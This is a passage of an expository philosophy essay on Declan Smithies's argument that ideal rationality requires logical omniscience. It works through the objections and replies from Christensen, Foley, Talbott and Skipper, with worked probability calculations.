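# Smithies's defense of logical omniscience as a requirement of ideal rationality

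## The requirement of logical omniscience and its critics before 2015

In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (2015), the philosopher Declan Smithies defends the claim that a perfectly rational thinker would be certain of every truth of logic, however obscure. The claim grew out of the practice of describing belief as a matter of degree. A person may be fairly sure that the train will be late, or nearly sure that the door is locked. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and reasonable belief, call such a degree of confidence a credence and measure it from 0 (certain that the proposition is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Many of them hold that rational credences must be probabilistically coherent, meaning that they obey the axioms of probability. Talbott (2005), in a review of David Christensen's *Putting Logic in its Place*, traces this view to the work of Frank Ramsey, Bruno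 de Finetti and Leonard Savage on rational choice.

There are three axioms:

1. No credence is below 0.
2. Every tautology has credence 1.
3. If P and Q cannot both be true, the credence in "P or Q" is the credence in P plus the credence in Q.

"Tautology" here means any necessary truth, so what the second axiom demands depends on the kind of necessity. If the axiom covered everything that is true in all ways the world could have been, a rational person would have to be certain that water is H2O, which chemists had to discover. David Chalmers proposed in 2011 that it should cover whatever ideal reasoning could establish conclusively without observation, including arithmetic. Smithies has some sympathy for including this wider class but argues only for the truths of logic, such as "it is raining or it is not". On that reading, the axioms require logical omniscience, which means being certain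 of every logical truth and never being less confident in a consequence than in what entails it.

### From the axioms to omniscience

The second axiom states the demand for certainty outright, so it can look as if someone simply wrote omniscience into the theory by hand. In fact most of it comes from the third. Suppose the second axiom covered only propositions of the form "P or not-P". Since P and not-P cannot both be true, the third axiom makes the credence in "P or not-P" the sum of the two credences, and that sum must be 1. As neither credence is below 0, neither is above 1. Now let P entail Q, so that Q is true whenever P is. Then P and not-Q cannot both be true, and the credence in "P or not-Q" is cr(P) + cr(not-Q), which again cannot exceed 1. But cr(not-Q) is 1 − cr(Q). It follows that

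cr(P) ≤ cr(Q).

A consequence must get at least as much credence as whatever entails it. Every logical truth, whatever its length, is a consequence of "P or not-P", which has credence 1, so every logical truth has credence 1. This result depends on the third axiom applying to any two propositions that "cannot both be true", whether or not the thinker has noticed that they are incompatible.

One traditional argument for obeying the probability axioms uses bets. In this argument, someone with credence 0.6 in P is willing to buy or sell, for $0.60, a ticket that pays $1 if P is true and nothing otherwise. Someone who also has credence 0.6 in not-P will buy tickets on both for a total of $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays $1, so the buyer loses $0.20 whatever happens. Similarly, someone with credence 0.9 in a tautology will sell for $0.90 a ticket that must pay $1, and so is sure to lose $0.10.

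An obvious objection to the Dutch book argument is that most people never bet with a bookmaker. Christensen's book, as Talbott reports, therefore recasts the argument so that it no longer depends on practical losses, treating the sure loss as a symptom of something wrong with the credences themselves. Another difficulty is that a sure loss may be hard to recognize. Anyone can see that a ticket on "it is raining or it is not" must pay, but if the tautology is ten pages long, the buyer may be as unaware as the seller that the seller is certain to lose.

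The result also does not depend on measuring confidence in numbers. Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, starts from the principle that one should be at least as confident of a proposition as of anything that entails it. It would be very odd, for example, to be more confident that the Yankees will win the World Series than that they will play in it. In classical logic every proposition entails every logical truth, because a logical truth cannot be false. So a rational person is at least as confident of a logical truth as of anything else, and equally confident of all logical truths. This counts against an objection, which Titelbaum first heard from Alan Hájek, that rationality governs only how attitudes fit together and cannot require an attitude to a single proposition. Titelbaum's principle is about how attitudes fit together, yet it requires a particular attitude to each logical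 truth. Titelbaum also points out that the requirement need not demand infinitely many beliefs, since it can take the form "if you have any attitude to this logical truth, be certain of it".

### Two readings of the idealization

Nobody satisfies the requirement of logical omniscience, and those who use it usually call it an idealization. Smithies distinguishes two meanings of that term. An idealization can be a false assumption that is kept because it is useful. For example, the Lotka–Volterra model of how populations rise and fall treats the number of animals as a continuous quantity. Ecologists know that this is false, but they keep the assumption because the mathematics is convenient and the predictions are close enough. Logical omniscience might likewise be a false statement about rationality that is harmless as long as one remembers that it is false. Or it might be a true statement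 about what perfect rationality consists in, just as it is true that a perfectly impartial judge has no favorites, even if no such judge has ever existed. Smithies defends the second reading.

The first view, that omniscience is only a convenient falsehood, is the more modest, but it implies that there should be a corrected theory without it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* observes that physicists who begin by ignoring friction later put it back and regard the corrected model as better, whereas many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final. Philosophers have tried to supply a corrected theory, Ian Hacking as early as 1967, but Titelbaum argues that no such theory can remove the requirement completely. Theories that Daniel Garber and Ellery Eells built in the 1980s let a person doubt logical truths that depend on "all" and "some", but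 still require certainty about those that depend only on "and", "or" and "not".

Even that limited permission weakens other rules of the theory. Suppose someone has credence 0.9 that if all humans are mortal, then the human Socrates is mortal. Such a theory then allows this person to be up to 0.1 more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates is. It also no longer guarantees that Socrates's mortality is evidence for the generalization. Removing logical omniscience from probability theory therefore removes some of the rules of consistent thinking that were the reason for having the theory. A stray by-product of the mathematics could be removed without such a loss, which is a good reason to doubt that omniscience is one. This does not yet show that rationality requires omniscience, since the rules worth keeping might extend only to consequences a person is able to work out.

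### How far people fall short

Christopher Cherniak (1983) complained that an idealized picture of memory had been "virtually universal in philosophy" and argued for a theory of minimal, as opposed to ideal, rationality. A calculation from his 1986 book, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, concerns the seemingly mild demand that a person's beliefs be consistent, meaning that they could all be true together. Coherence includes this demand for anything a person is certain of, because someone with credence 1 in each of several propositions must have credence 1 in their conjunction and credence 0 in any contradiction.

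The elementary test for consistency is a truth table, which has one row for every combination of true and false. Two independent propositions need four rows, three need eight, and each further proposition doubles the table. For 140 logically independent beliefs there are 2^140 rows, or about 1.4 × 10^42. The encyclopedia gives the time for an ultra-fast supercomputer as 20 billion years, which is longer than the age of the universe. That figure is, if anything, generous, since it assumes about 2 × 10^24 rows a second; at 10^18 rows a second the job would take some 4 × 10^16 years. Better hardware hardly helps, because a machine a million times faster could handle only about 20 more beliefs in the same time. (The encyclopedia describes the 10^42 items as pairs of beliefs, which is a slip. There are only 9,730 pairs, and checking them would not be enough: "P", "if P then Q" and "not-Q" are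 inconsistent together although any two of them are compatible.)

Truth tables are clumsy, and clever programs can settle many large cases faster. But the problem is NP-complete, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains, so a method that was quick in every case would also yield quick methods for a very large family of problems that most specialists believe have none. Logic with "all" and "some" is harder still, because although a program can list its truths one after another, no program can determine, for every formula, whether it is on the list.

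Ordinary failures of logical omniscience can occur with far fewer than 140 beliefs. Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and others found that people, including those trained in statistics, violate the laws of probability in quite simple cases. As Schwarz points out in *Logical omniscience*, "credence" is a theoretical term, so nobody directly observes a credence below 1 in a necessary truth. We observe people who say that they do not know the 12th digit of pi, or who miscount their change and complain that it is wrong. Still, the natural explanation is that people are not logically omniscient, and the burden of proof is on anyone who prefers another explanation.

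### Foley's objection and Christensen's answer

Critics including Hacking, Cherniak, Alvin Goldman, Philip Kitcher and Richard Foley doubted that rules for imaginary, logically omniscient thinkers have any bearing on real ones. One version of this doubt is the feasibility objection, that rationality cannot require what no human can achieve. Smithies would later answer it at length, but Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, had already provided a short reply. He remarks that no car can be perfectly efficient, yet a car is better the closer it comes to perfect efficiency, other things being equal. Complete freedom from wishful thinking may be just as unattainable for humans, but that doesn't make it a worse ideal.

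Foley had challenged this kind of reply in 1993, in a passage that Smithies quotes. He argued that if a logically omniscient point of view is an ideal that people can approximate more or less well, so is the empirically omniscient point of view of someone who knows every fact about the world. If being able to approximate an ideal made every gap in logical knowledge a departure from ideal rationality, there would be "an equally good reason" to say the same of every gap in factual knowledge. However, a detective who follows good but misleading evidence to the wrong suspect has made a mistake without being irrational. Garber had put the complaint more bluntly in 1983, in words that Titelbaum quotes, saying that it should be no more irrational not to know the least prime above one million than not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

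This objection is harder to answer than the one about human limits, because it doesn't assume that ideals must be attainable. Answering it requires a reason to treat logic and fact differently.

Christensen's *Putting Logic in its Place* (2004) uses an example to distinguish failures of logic from ignorance of facts. Kelly can see a grizzly bear cub close by and knows that such a cub means danger for everyone around it, yet she fails to conclude that she herself is in danger. Cherry knows the same thing about grizzly cubs but has no idea that Kelly is close to one, so she too fails to conclude that Kelly is in danger. Both women miss the same truth, but only Kelly seems to have reasoned badly. Kelly could reach the conclusion from what she already knows, whereas Cherry would need more information.

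Christensen generalizes from there. Much bad thinking consists in ignoring logical relations between propositions, as when someone believes a conjunction more strongly than one of its parts. Removing such mistakes one by one until none is left results in logical omniscience. Removing every mistake in the handling of evidence does not lead to empirical omniscience, because a person can handle limited evidence perfectly and remain ignorant of most things. Christensen thus answers Foley with a reason, drawn from ordinary judgments of rationality, why perfect reasoning should include logical but not empirical omniscience.

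Christensen's bear cub case shows that some logical lapses are failures of rationality in a way that plain ignorance of fact is not, but it does not show that all of them are. Kelly's inference takes a single step from two premises she has in mind, and her safety is at stake. Talbott objects that Christensen generalizes from this one case to the rest. People also judge some failures to collect evidence irrational, as Christensen admits, and one could use the same pattern of argument to set up an ideal of collecting all possible evidence. There are also logical failures that nobody would call irrational. Most logicians of the early twentieth century were confident of the premises of Gödel's incompleteness proof, yet its conclusion surprised them.

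The first half of this seems weaker than the second. Someone who neglects to look for evidence may still respond perfectly to the evidence they have, and Christensen's ideal concerns only that response. Gödel's proof is a harder case for him, because the logicians it surprised already had everything they needed. Talbott also sketches a rival theory that explains Kelly's case equally well. It requires people to respect only short and simple deductions, and allows that two of these in a row may not make a short and simple one. Kelly violates that rule, but the surprised logicians need not have. The bear cub example therefore doesn't favor full omniscience over a much milder requirement. It does help Christensen that a milder requirement is hard to justify. If each step in a long proof is compulsory, it is odd for the whole to be optional, and Titelbaum notes that those who limit the requirement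 to obvious truths owe an account of obviousness as much as its defenders do.

Talbott's other example is the trillionth digit of pi. The digit is 2, and Christensen's ideal thinker would know this without looking it up. In Talbott's view, a person without a computer or reference source does best to give each of the ten digits a credence of 0.1, and could become confident that the digit is 2 only by trusting a machine or an informant. The example comes from arithmetic, but whether the axioms of arithmetic entail that the digit is 2 is a question of logic, so the same difficulty arises. The ideal doesn't help a person work out how confident to be. Talbott adds that some philosophers have argued for replacing classical logic. If they could reasonably give their proposals any credence, then it can be reasonable to be less than certain of some classical truths. Christensen's book contains no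 reply to this argument.

By 2007 Christensen had doubts of his own about the requirement. Suppose that I prove a theorem and check the proof several times. I have made mistakes in checked work before, so I should give some small credence to the possibility that I have made one here and that the theorem is false. My credence in the theorem must then be below 1, even though it is a truth of logic and I have a correct proof of it. This doubt does not come from human limits, because I may be quite capable of certainty here and certainty still looks unreasonable. Imagining a thinker who never errs does not obviously help, since she might not be in a position to be sure that she never errs. Christensen concluded that the claim that ideally rational agents are coherent is "probably false".

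## Smithies's 2015 argument

### The feasibility objection in five steps

In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, Smithies writes out the feasibility objection as an argument with five steps:

1. If rationality requires me to be logically omniscient, then I ought to be.
2. If I ought to be logically omniscient, then I can be.
3. So if rationality requires me to be logically omniscient, then I can be.
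4. I cannot be logically omniscient.
5. So rationality does not require it.

The argument is valid, so Smithies has to reject a premise, but he accepts that humans cannot be logically omniscient. There are infinitely many logical truths and no limit to their length, so some are too long for any finite mind to take in. Restricting the requirement to propositions that a person can grasp doesn't help much, because people can fully understand a proposition and still be unable to tell whether it is a logical truth.

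The manuscript of the paper adds a further reason, which contains a mistake. Smithies writes there that logical truths are undecidable and that no algorithm could therefore generate all of them. The logic of "all" and "some", called first-order logic, is indeed undecidable, but an algorithm can generate all its truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* gives the relevant result, which Kurt Gödel proved in his doctoral thesis: a first-order formula is provable from the axioms if and only if it is logically valid. A proof is a finite string of symbols, and a program can check whether a given string is a proof. A program that goes through all strings in order of length, and prints the last line of every proof it finds, will therefore print every logical truth sooner or later. The logic is still undecidable, because if a formula has not appeared after a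 billion steps, it may still appear or it may never do so, and there is no general way to calculate how long to wait. (Smithies's claim would be true of second-order logic, which also generalizes over properties, but his argument does not depend on using it.)

The premise that humans cannot comply still holds after this correction. At any moment the program has printed only finitely many logical truths, but the requirement is to be certain of all of them at once. Even one short formula may have no proof short enough for anyone to read in a lifetime.

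The remaining two premises, about what people ought to do, together imply that people are rationally required to do only what they are able to do. Smithies offers psychiatric delusions as a counterexample. Patients with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse, and patients with Cotard delusion believe that they are dead. They cannot give up these beliefs, yet the beliefs are plainly irrational. If inability excused people from the requirements of rationality, a delusion would stop being irrational once it became incurable.

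A critic could reply that we judge these patients by what a normal human can do, and that no normal human can be logically omniscient. Smithies asks why the limits of the species should matter if the limits of the individual do not. This seems to me a fair question, but it mostly shifts the burden of proof, since a standard based on normal human ability is at least coherent. His comparison with other ideals supports him better. Perfect chess play, perfect morality and a complete scientific understanding may all be beyond any human, but we still use these ideals to judge some performances as better than others.

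If the two premises cannot both be true, Smithies says, which one is false depends on what "ought" means. In a "thin" sense, people ought to do whatever a standard calls for, whether or not they can. Richard Feldman's examples are chefs, who ought to cook well, and jugglers, who ought not to drop anything, however bad they are at it. In a "thick" sense, people ought to do only what they could fairly be blamed for not doing, which depends on their abilities. On the thin reading, people ought to be logically omniscient if rationality requires it, but it does not follow that they can be. On the thick reading, "ought" does imply "can", but a requirement of rationality no longer implies that people ought to comply, since nobody could fairly blame them for failing. The argument looks sound only to a reader who switches between the two meanings.

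This is a good answer to the feasibility objection, but it doesn't give a reason to accept logical omniscience. Any standard comes with a thin "ought". One could say in the same thin sense that everyone ought to know every fact about the world, the standard Foley raised in his objection. Smithies therefore still needs to show that rationality in particular requires logical omniscience.

### Ideal and ordinary standards

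Smithies also has to deal with the fact that people often regard uncertainty about logic as reasonable. Christensen, for example, remarked that he should not bet his house against a nickel that his proof of a theorem was correct, even though he had checked it several times.

The arithmetic is on his side. Suppose that the house is worth $300,000 and that *p* is the chance that the proof is wrong. The bet wins $0.05 with probability 1 − *p* and loses $300,000 with probability *p*, so it is worth taking only if

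0.05 × (1 − *p*) > 300,000 × *p*,

which means that *p* must be below about 1 in 6 million. Few people who have ever balanced a checkbook could claim that record. Someone who makes an undetected mistake in one checked proof out of a thousand would lose about $300 per bet on average. But if certainty about the theorem were reasonable, *p* would be 0 and the nickel would be free money.

Smithies responds by distinguishing two standards of rationality. Ideal standards ignore human limitations and require taking the bet, because the theorem is a logical truth. Ordinary standards take those limitations into account and require refusing it. He does not think there is any further question about which standard is correct. Still, we hold people responsible only for meeting ordinary standards, so someone who has bet the house can't escape criticism by pointing out that an ideal thinker would have done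 the same.

Smithies says that the ideal standards matter to humans because ordinary standards are approximations to them. But Smithies denies that credences are always more rational the closer they are to the ideal ones, and gives an example. Suppose someone is handed a mixed list of 50 theorems and 50 anti-theorems (the negations of theorems), all so complicated that they can do no better than chance at telling them apart. An ideal thinker would have credence 1 in each theorem and 0 in each anti-theorem. For this person, the reasonable credence is 0.5 in every item, and it would be unreasonable to move toward the ideal by guessing.

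Smithies gives no scores, but a common measure of accuracy makes the example more precise. For each item, take the difference between the credence and the truth (1 for a theorem, 0 for an anti-theorem), square it, and add up the results, so that a lower total is better. Omniscience scores 0. Credence 0.5 throughout scores 100 × 0.25 = 25. Guessing at chance, with credence 1 in whatever I guess to be a theorem and 0 in the rest, has an expected score of 50, because about half the guesses will be wrong and each wrong guess costs a full point. More cautious guessing is also worse than not guessing. If I give 0.5 + *d* to the items that I guess to be theorems and 0.5 − *d* to the others, the expected total is

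25 + 100*d*²,

which is lowest when *d* is 0. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, it is 26.

These are only expected scores. A guesser who happened to get all 100 right would score 0, the same as an omniscient thinker, so a measure of how close credences are to the ideal cannot distinguish the two. Smithies thinks the lucky guesser is far from ideally rational, because rationality depends on how close a person's reasoning comes to ideal reasoning. This changes the lesson of Christensen's comparison with cars, which are better the nearer they come to perfect efficiency. A person who can't tell theorems from anti-theorems doesn't become more rational by getting nearer to the ideal credences.

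Smithies then derives the ordinary standard from the ideal one by ranking a person's options by ideal standards, removing those the person could not take on the basis of good enough reasoning, and choosing the best of the rest. He illustrates this with Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has suffered a humiliating defeat. A perfectly reasonable player would shake the winner's hand, but this player is so angry that he might hit the winner with his racquet if he came close. The most reasonable thing he can do is leave the court at once. Similarly, people like Christensen can accept the bet and win, but not on the basis of reasoning that makes accepting it any better than a reckless gamble.

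The procedure explains why the best available option may look unlike the ideal one. It gives much less guidance on exact credences. For the list of 100 items, the right credence is clearly 0.5 because the person is exactly at chance. But for a theorem that someone has checked three times, Smithies says only that the right credence may be high but less than 1. He does not say how good "good enough" reasoning must be.

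### Why logic differs from fact

To answer Foley, Smithies must explain why perfect rationality should exclude ignorance of logic but allow all other ignorance. He begins with Descartes's demon, an imaginary being with the power to make anything seem true. Suppose that the demon gives me a lifetime of false experiences of trees and tables. Almost all my beliefs about the world are then false, but I may be as rational as anyone, since I believe what my experience indicates. Now suppose that the demon makes it seem to me that contradictions can be true, or that "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet" together prove that it rained. If I believe these things because they seem true, the demon appears to have damaged my rationality. Smithies says the same about a victim who merely has no opinion on whether contradictions are false. She differs from a blind person, who lacks information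 but may reason perfectly well.

Smithies concedes that philosophers can resist either half of this contrast. Michael Huemer's theory implies that the victim who is wrong about logic can be fully rational, and Timothy Williamson denies that the victim who is wrong about trees and tables is fully rational. The example also faces the same difficulty as Christensen's bear cub example. The demon's victims are wrong about the most elementary logic, so the example supports the claim that rationality rules out a great deal of logical error, but it does not show that rationality rules out being unsure of a theorem ten pages long.

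Smithies partly closes this gap by arguing that uncertainty about logic spreads to other subjects. If I doubt the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q", I may be very confident that I am near a bear cub and certain that I am in danger if I am near one, yet much less confident that I am in danger. My doubt about the rule makes my reasoning about bears worse. Smithies concludes that, since rationality consists in reasoning well, ideal rationality rules out doubt about logic.

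An obvious reply is that someone can reason well with a rule without having any beliefs about it, as most people do, or even while holding a false theory about it that never affects their reasoning. Smithies answers that an ideal reasoner would work out the truths of logic and bring their reasoning into line with them. This is a plausible description of an ideal, but it offers little to persuade a critic who doubts that ideal rationality requires so much.

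Smithies assumes that rationality requires a belief only when a person has sufficient reason for it. If rationality requires certainty about every logical truth, then people must already have sufficient reason to be certain of every logical truth, including those that nobody has ever considered. Experience cannot be the source of this justification. According to Huemer's principle of phenomenal conservatism, if something seems true to you, you thereby have some justification for believing it, though other evidence may take it away. If such seemings were the only source of justification, people would often have justification for logical falsehoods that seem true and none for logical truths that don't. Counting only accurate seemings would remove the justification for falsehoods but would still leave people with none for the many theorems that don't seem true to anyone.

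Smithies proposes instead that if a proposition is a truth of logic, that fact alone gives everyone conclusive reason to believe it, and no experience can take that reason away. Justification for beliefs about the world comes from experience, which may be misleading or incomplete. A person who responds perfectly to both experience and the logical facts can therefore be wrong about the world but not about logic.

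Some consequences of this are startling. For example, it is a truth of logic that if certain axioms of set theory are true, then so is Fermat's last theorem. On this view, mathematicians of the 1930s who understood that statement had conclusive justification for it, some sixty years before Andrew Wiles found a proof. Smithies limits the requirement to propositions built from concepts that the person has, or would have if ideally rational, but this limit would not exclude the mathematicians. The proposal explains why logic and fact should differ, if they do. However, Smithies designed it to explain that difference, so Foley could fairly ask for another reason to believe it.

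The distinction between propositional and doxastic justification makes these consequences easier to accept. Propositional justification is having sufficient reason to believe something, whether or not one believes it. Doxastic justification is believing it on the basis of good reasoning. Smithies imagines two people, Good and Bad, who believe the same complicated theorem. Good has proved it and Bad has guessed. On his account they have equally strong propositional justification, because the theorem is equally true for both, but only Good's belief is doxastically justified. Guessing could just as easily have led Bad to believe a false formula.

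Bad believes a logical truth, which could not have been false, so Smithies cannot fault the belief on the ground that it could easily have been false. Following Ernest Sosa, he looks at the disposition behind the belief and asks what other beliefs it tends to produce. He compares the case to looking at a hen with 48 speckles. My visual experience may represent all 48, which gives me reason to believe that there are 48. But if I would have said "48" just as readily on seeing 47 or 49, my belief is not justified.

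Working through a proof therefore enables Good to make proper use of a reason to believe the theorem that both of them already had, rather than providing a new one. A reliable clairvoyant who saw which formulas were theorems would be justified without any proof, though humans are far more reliable when they have one. Good is still not perfectly reliable, so certainty would not be doxastically justified even for Good, who should not bet everything on the theorem.

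### The reason-distorting drug

A case in Christensen's 2007 paper challenges Smithies's view much more than the house bet does. Christensen has coffee with his friend Jocko and then proves a theorem, T. His palms are sweaty with excitement. He checks the proof several times and is satisfied. A trusted colleague tells him that Jocko has been putting a drug in people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of those who take it highly prone to mistakes in reasoning, and the other 1% are immune. The victims notice nothing wrong with their thinking, and most notice only that their palms are unusually sweaty.

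Suppose that Christensen is in fact immune and that his proof is correct. It still seems that he should become much less confident of T. Let E be the proposition that he has come to believe T falsely because of a mistake. E and T cannot both be true, so a coherent person's credences in them cannot add up to more than 1. If the colleague's warning makes it reasonable to give E a credence of 0.3, the credence in T can be at most 0.7, but logical omniscience requires it to be 1. The usual rule for learning from evidence is no help, since it sets the new credence in T to the old probability of T given the evidence. If D is the colleague's report and T has probability 1, then

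P(T | D) = P(T and D) / P(D) = P(D) / P(D) = 1.

No warning of any kind could lower it.

Christensen finds it dogmatic to defend certainty by arguing that T is certain, that E is false if T is true, and that E is therefore certainly false, even when the person arguing this happens to be immune. He grants that the immune person has reasoned better than the drugged one, but both have the same evidence that they have made a mistake, and neither may ignore it. He concludes that three ideals conflict. A person's beliefs should respect logic, fit the evidence, and reflect what the person thinks about the reliability of their own reasoning. Someone with limited information cannot fully satisfy all three. Christensen still regards each as a genuine ideal, just as simplicity and fit with the data are both virtues of a scientific theory even when a scientist has to trade some of one for more of the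 other.

Smithies agrees that it would be wrong for Christensen, or any human, to dismiss the warning. The warning is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well one has reasoned. Christensen thinks such evidence weakens the reason to be certain of T, but Smithies thinks that reason comes from a logical fact and cannot be weakened. He argues instead that the warning prevents a person's certainty from being doxastically justified. A human who dismisses the warning after a correct proof would also dismiss it after a faulty one, and that disposition is too unreliable to produce justified certainty, even when the proof happens to be correct.

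Smithies himself asks why the warning should lower the credence that ordinary standards recommend, since it is misleading and so changes neither the quality of the proof nor which credence is ideal. He replies that a person's reasoning now includes their response to the warning, and humans are bad at judging when they may safely ignore such warnings. Two people who are equally good at logic may therefore reasonably have different credences in T if only one of them has heard about the coffee.

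In *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*, Smithies later restated this answer with the example of a pilot who correctly works out that there is enough fuel for a detour. A faulty instrument then indicates a risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs thinking without the victim noticing. The pilot's figures for distance and fuel still entail that there is enough fuel, and adding the premise "I am probably hypoxic" cannot change that. Smithies therefore argues that the conclusion is as well supported as before. A pilot who disregards the warning is still unjustified, because the same stubbornness would lead him to ignore a co-pilot who had spotted a real mistake.

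The point about entailment is correct, but it will not persuade everyone. It shows that the warning leaves the support unchanged if a conclusion always has at least as much support as the premises that entail it. Someone who follows Christensen will say that a conclusion has that much support only for a person who can rely on having seen the entailment correctly, which the warning puts in doubt.

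An ideal agent, in Smithies's sense, responds perfectly to logical facts and would never accept a faulty proof, so she can argue from the certainty of T to the falsity of E without being dogmatic. She doesn't need to be immune to drugs. A drug could make her less than ideal, but she can have a perfect ability while being in danger of losing it. She also doesn't need to know that she is ideal, which would be a strange requirement for someone who may be ignorant of most facts about the world, including facts about herself.

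Christensen had already argued that such an agent would be in an odd position. Suppose that she is certain of 10,000 theorems but only moderately confident of her ability to recognize theorems. She can then count 10,000 successes and no errors, which she must attribute to either amazing luck or amazing ability. If she concludes that she has the ability, she is like a driver who reads the fuel gauge, assumes that the tank contains what the gauge shows, and concludes from the match that the gauge is accurate.

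Smithies accepts that an ideally rational agent may have to believe that she reached the truth by luck. She can be certain that each of her beliefs about logic is true and that she has conclusive reason for it, while doubting whether she reached it by good reasoning. If she has strong enough evidence that someone has drugged her, she should think that she probably reasoned badly and arrived at the truth anyway. Smithies considers this state of mind unusual but consistent. It would be incoherent to think "T is true, but I have no reason to believe it", but a sensible person might think "T is true, but I may believe it for the wrong reasons". Mattias Skipper later objected to this belief in one's own luck.

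If Smithies is right, an ideal agent can satisfy all three of Christensen's ideals, and the conflict between them arises only for humans and other imperfect reasoners. The ideal hardest to reconcile with Smithies's description requires a person's beliefs to reflect her view of her own reliability. His ideal agent may think that her reasoning about T was probably bad and remain completely certain of T. Christensen meant the ideal to rule out this combination, so Smithies has to read it more weakly, as forbidding only doubts about whether one has good reason for the belief.

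## Replies and counter-replies, 2016 to 2026

### The lucky logician

Smithies's ideal agent can think that she probably botched a proof and still be certain of the theorem. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, argues that this is irrational for anyone, however good at logic. His version of Christensen's drug case concerns Dr. Smart, who never makes a mistake in deduction. A faulty proof can lead to a true conclusion only by accident, so if she remains certain of her theorem after being warned that she has been drugged, she must think that she made a mistake and got the right answer anyway. He adds that the attitude looks worse with repetition, because if she is drugged again for each new proof, she must believe in an incredible run of luck.

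Whether she must believe this depends on how the druggings are related. Suppose that the drug impairs 99% of people, as in Christensen's original case, that an impaired person's proofs reach true conclusions half the time, and that an immune person's always do. Dr. Smart is certain of each theorem, so whenever she notices that she has concluded one, she can count it as a success. The usual rule for learning from evidence then gives the chance that she is impaired, after *n* theorems, as

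0.99 × 0.5^*n* / (0.99 × 0.5^*n* + 0.01) = 99 / (99 + 2^*n*).

The probability that she is not immune is 98% after one theorem, so she should think that she was lucky. It falls to 44% after seven theorems and about 9% after ten. By then she should believe that she is immune and did not need luck.

This calculation treats immunity as a lasting trait. If each drugging uses a different drug, with a separate 1% chance of immunity, each proof is still 98% likely to have come from impaired reasoning. Skipper's description then fits, since the probability of reaching ten true conclusions out of ten was only about 1 in 930. But a sensible agent would also consider a single explanation for all the cases, such as a general resistance to drugs. If she initially gives that explanation a probability of one in a thousand, the probability rises to about 48% after ten theorems and 99.9% after twenty. So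 a longer series doesn't force her into an ever more absurd belief in her own luck, because she should eventually give that belief up. Smithies's description of the ideal agent as thinking that she probably reasoned badly is therefore accurate only for the first few theorems.

But the ideal agent has now used the theorems to certify the reasoning by which she reached them. Christensen warned against this with his example of a driver who checks a fuel gauge against its own readings. Smithies can reply that the driver knows about the fuel only from the gauge, whereas the ideal agent's reason to be certain of a theorem is the logical fact itself, which doesn't depend on how reliable she is. Christensen would presumably answer that the fact is no use to her unless she can recognize it, and the drug puts that ability in doubt. The objection from luck thus returns to the disagreement of 2007 over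 whether a logical fact can justify certainty in someone who has reason to distrust her grasp of it. Neither side has conceded, and Christensen repeated in 2023 that even an ideally rational person should lose confidence in such a case. Schwarz, in *Christensen on ideal rationality*, is inclined to agree that the evidence should lower a person's confidence, but denies that this holds for someone who is ideally rational.

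Smithies has since defended the belief in luck that he accepted in 2015. He says that coincidences happen, though they are improbable beforehand, and that strong enough evidence can make it reasonable to believe in one. He imagines a mother who knows that good evidence supports her son's innocence but suspects that she believes in it out of wishful thinking. She can coherently tell herself that she believes the right thing for the wrong reasons. This state of mind is believable, but the mother doubts her motives and could still go over the evidence again or ask a friend to do so, whereas Dr. Smart has reason to doubt the ability she would use to go over her proof.

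### A reason that its owner cannot use

Skipper also objects to the gap that Smithies allows between having a reason and being able to use it. In Skipper's view, a person has propositional justification for a belief only if that person could, in principle, hold it in a doxastically justified way. His example is Fred, a baseball fan who has strong evidence that the Red Sox will win the trophy but believes it out of wishful thinking. Fred may be psychologically unable to base his belief on the evidence, but nothing in the evidence itself prevents him from doing so. By contrast, a human who proves a theorem and is then warned about the drug still has, according to Smithies, conclusive reason to be certain of the theorem, yet the warning is part of his evidence and prevents him from being certain in a justified way.

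Smithies says that retaining knowledge in such cases is impossible only in practice, for "creatures like us". An ideal agent with the same evidence could stay certain, because she would do so only when her proof was good. This satisfies Skipper's principle as he explains it, since he allows for psychological impossibility and requires only that the evidence not be the obstacle. It satisfies the principle less well if "in principle" covers only what people could do with the minds they have. Fred needs to make better use of ordinary abilities, whereas the human logician would need superhuman ones. Skipper leaves the phrase vague on purpose and admits that his principle may have exceptions, so this criticism doesn't refute Smithies, but it does show how little propositional justification, as Smithies understands it, has to do with anything a person could act on.

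Skipper suggests that logic may restrict only how people reason, not what they end up believing. An ideal thinker would then never reason fallaciously, but could still doubt a theorem. He doesn't think it would help to limit the requirement of omniscience to agents who have no evidence about their own reliability. Such an agent could not rule out a priori that she makes mistakes, and this alone should leave her a little unsure.

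Smithies (2023), *The epistemic role of consciousness*, a summary of his 2019 book of the same name, contains an argument that bears on this suggestion. On this argument, an ideally rational person's beliefs fit her opinions about what she has reason to believe. If she doubts that a conclusion follows from her premises, she will hold back from the conclusion, and so her reasoning will be fallacious. The 2015 argument had trouble with someone who holds a false theory about a rule but reasons perfectly well with the rule. The newer argument partly repairs this, because that combination is impossible if her beliefs have to fit her theory. It still doesn't cover someone who reasons well and has no opinion about the rule. Nor will it persuade Skipper, who would deny that losing confidence in response to a warning is a fallacy.

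*The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* also makes the ideal more demanding, because ideally rational people must now be certain of what their evidence supports, as well as of logic. Howell explains in a review of the book that Smithies denies anyone can have misleading evidence about what their evidence supports. People can have misleading evidence only about how well they have responded to their evidence. This removes the conflict that Christensen saw between respecting one's evidence and having beliefs that fit together, but only for readers who accept omniscience about what evidence supports in order to save logical omniscience.

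### Following a rule and trying to follow it

If the evidence still supports certainty after a warning, it is puzzling that a human should give it up. In 2015 Smithies answered by ranking the options a person could take on the basis of good enough reasoning. In his later essay on higher-order evidence, he explains why humans should give up certainty by distinguishing following a rule from trying to follow it.

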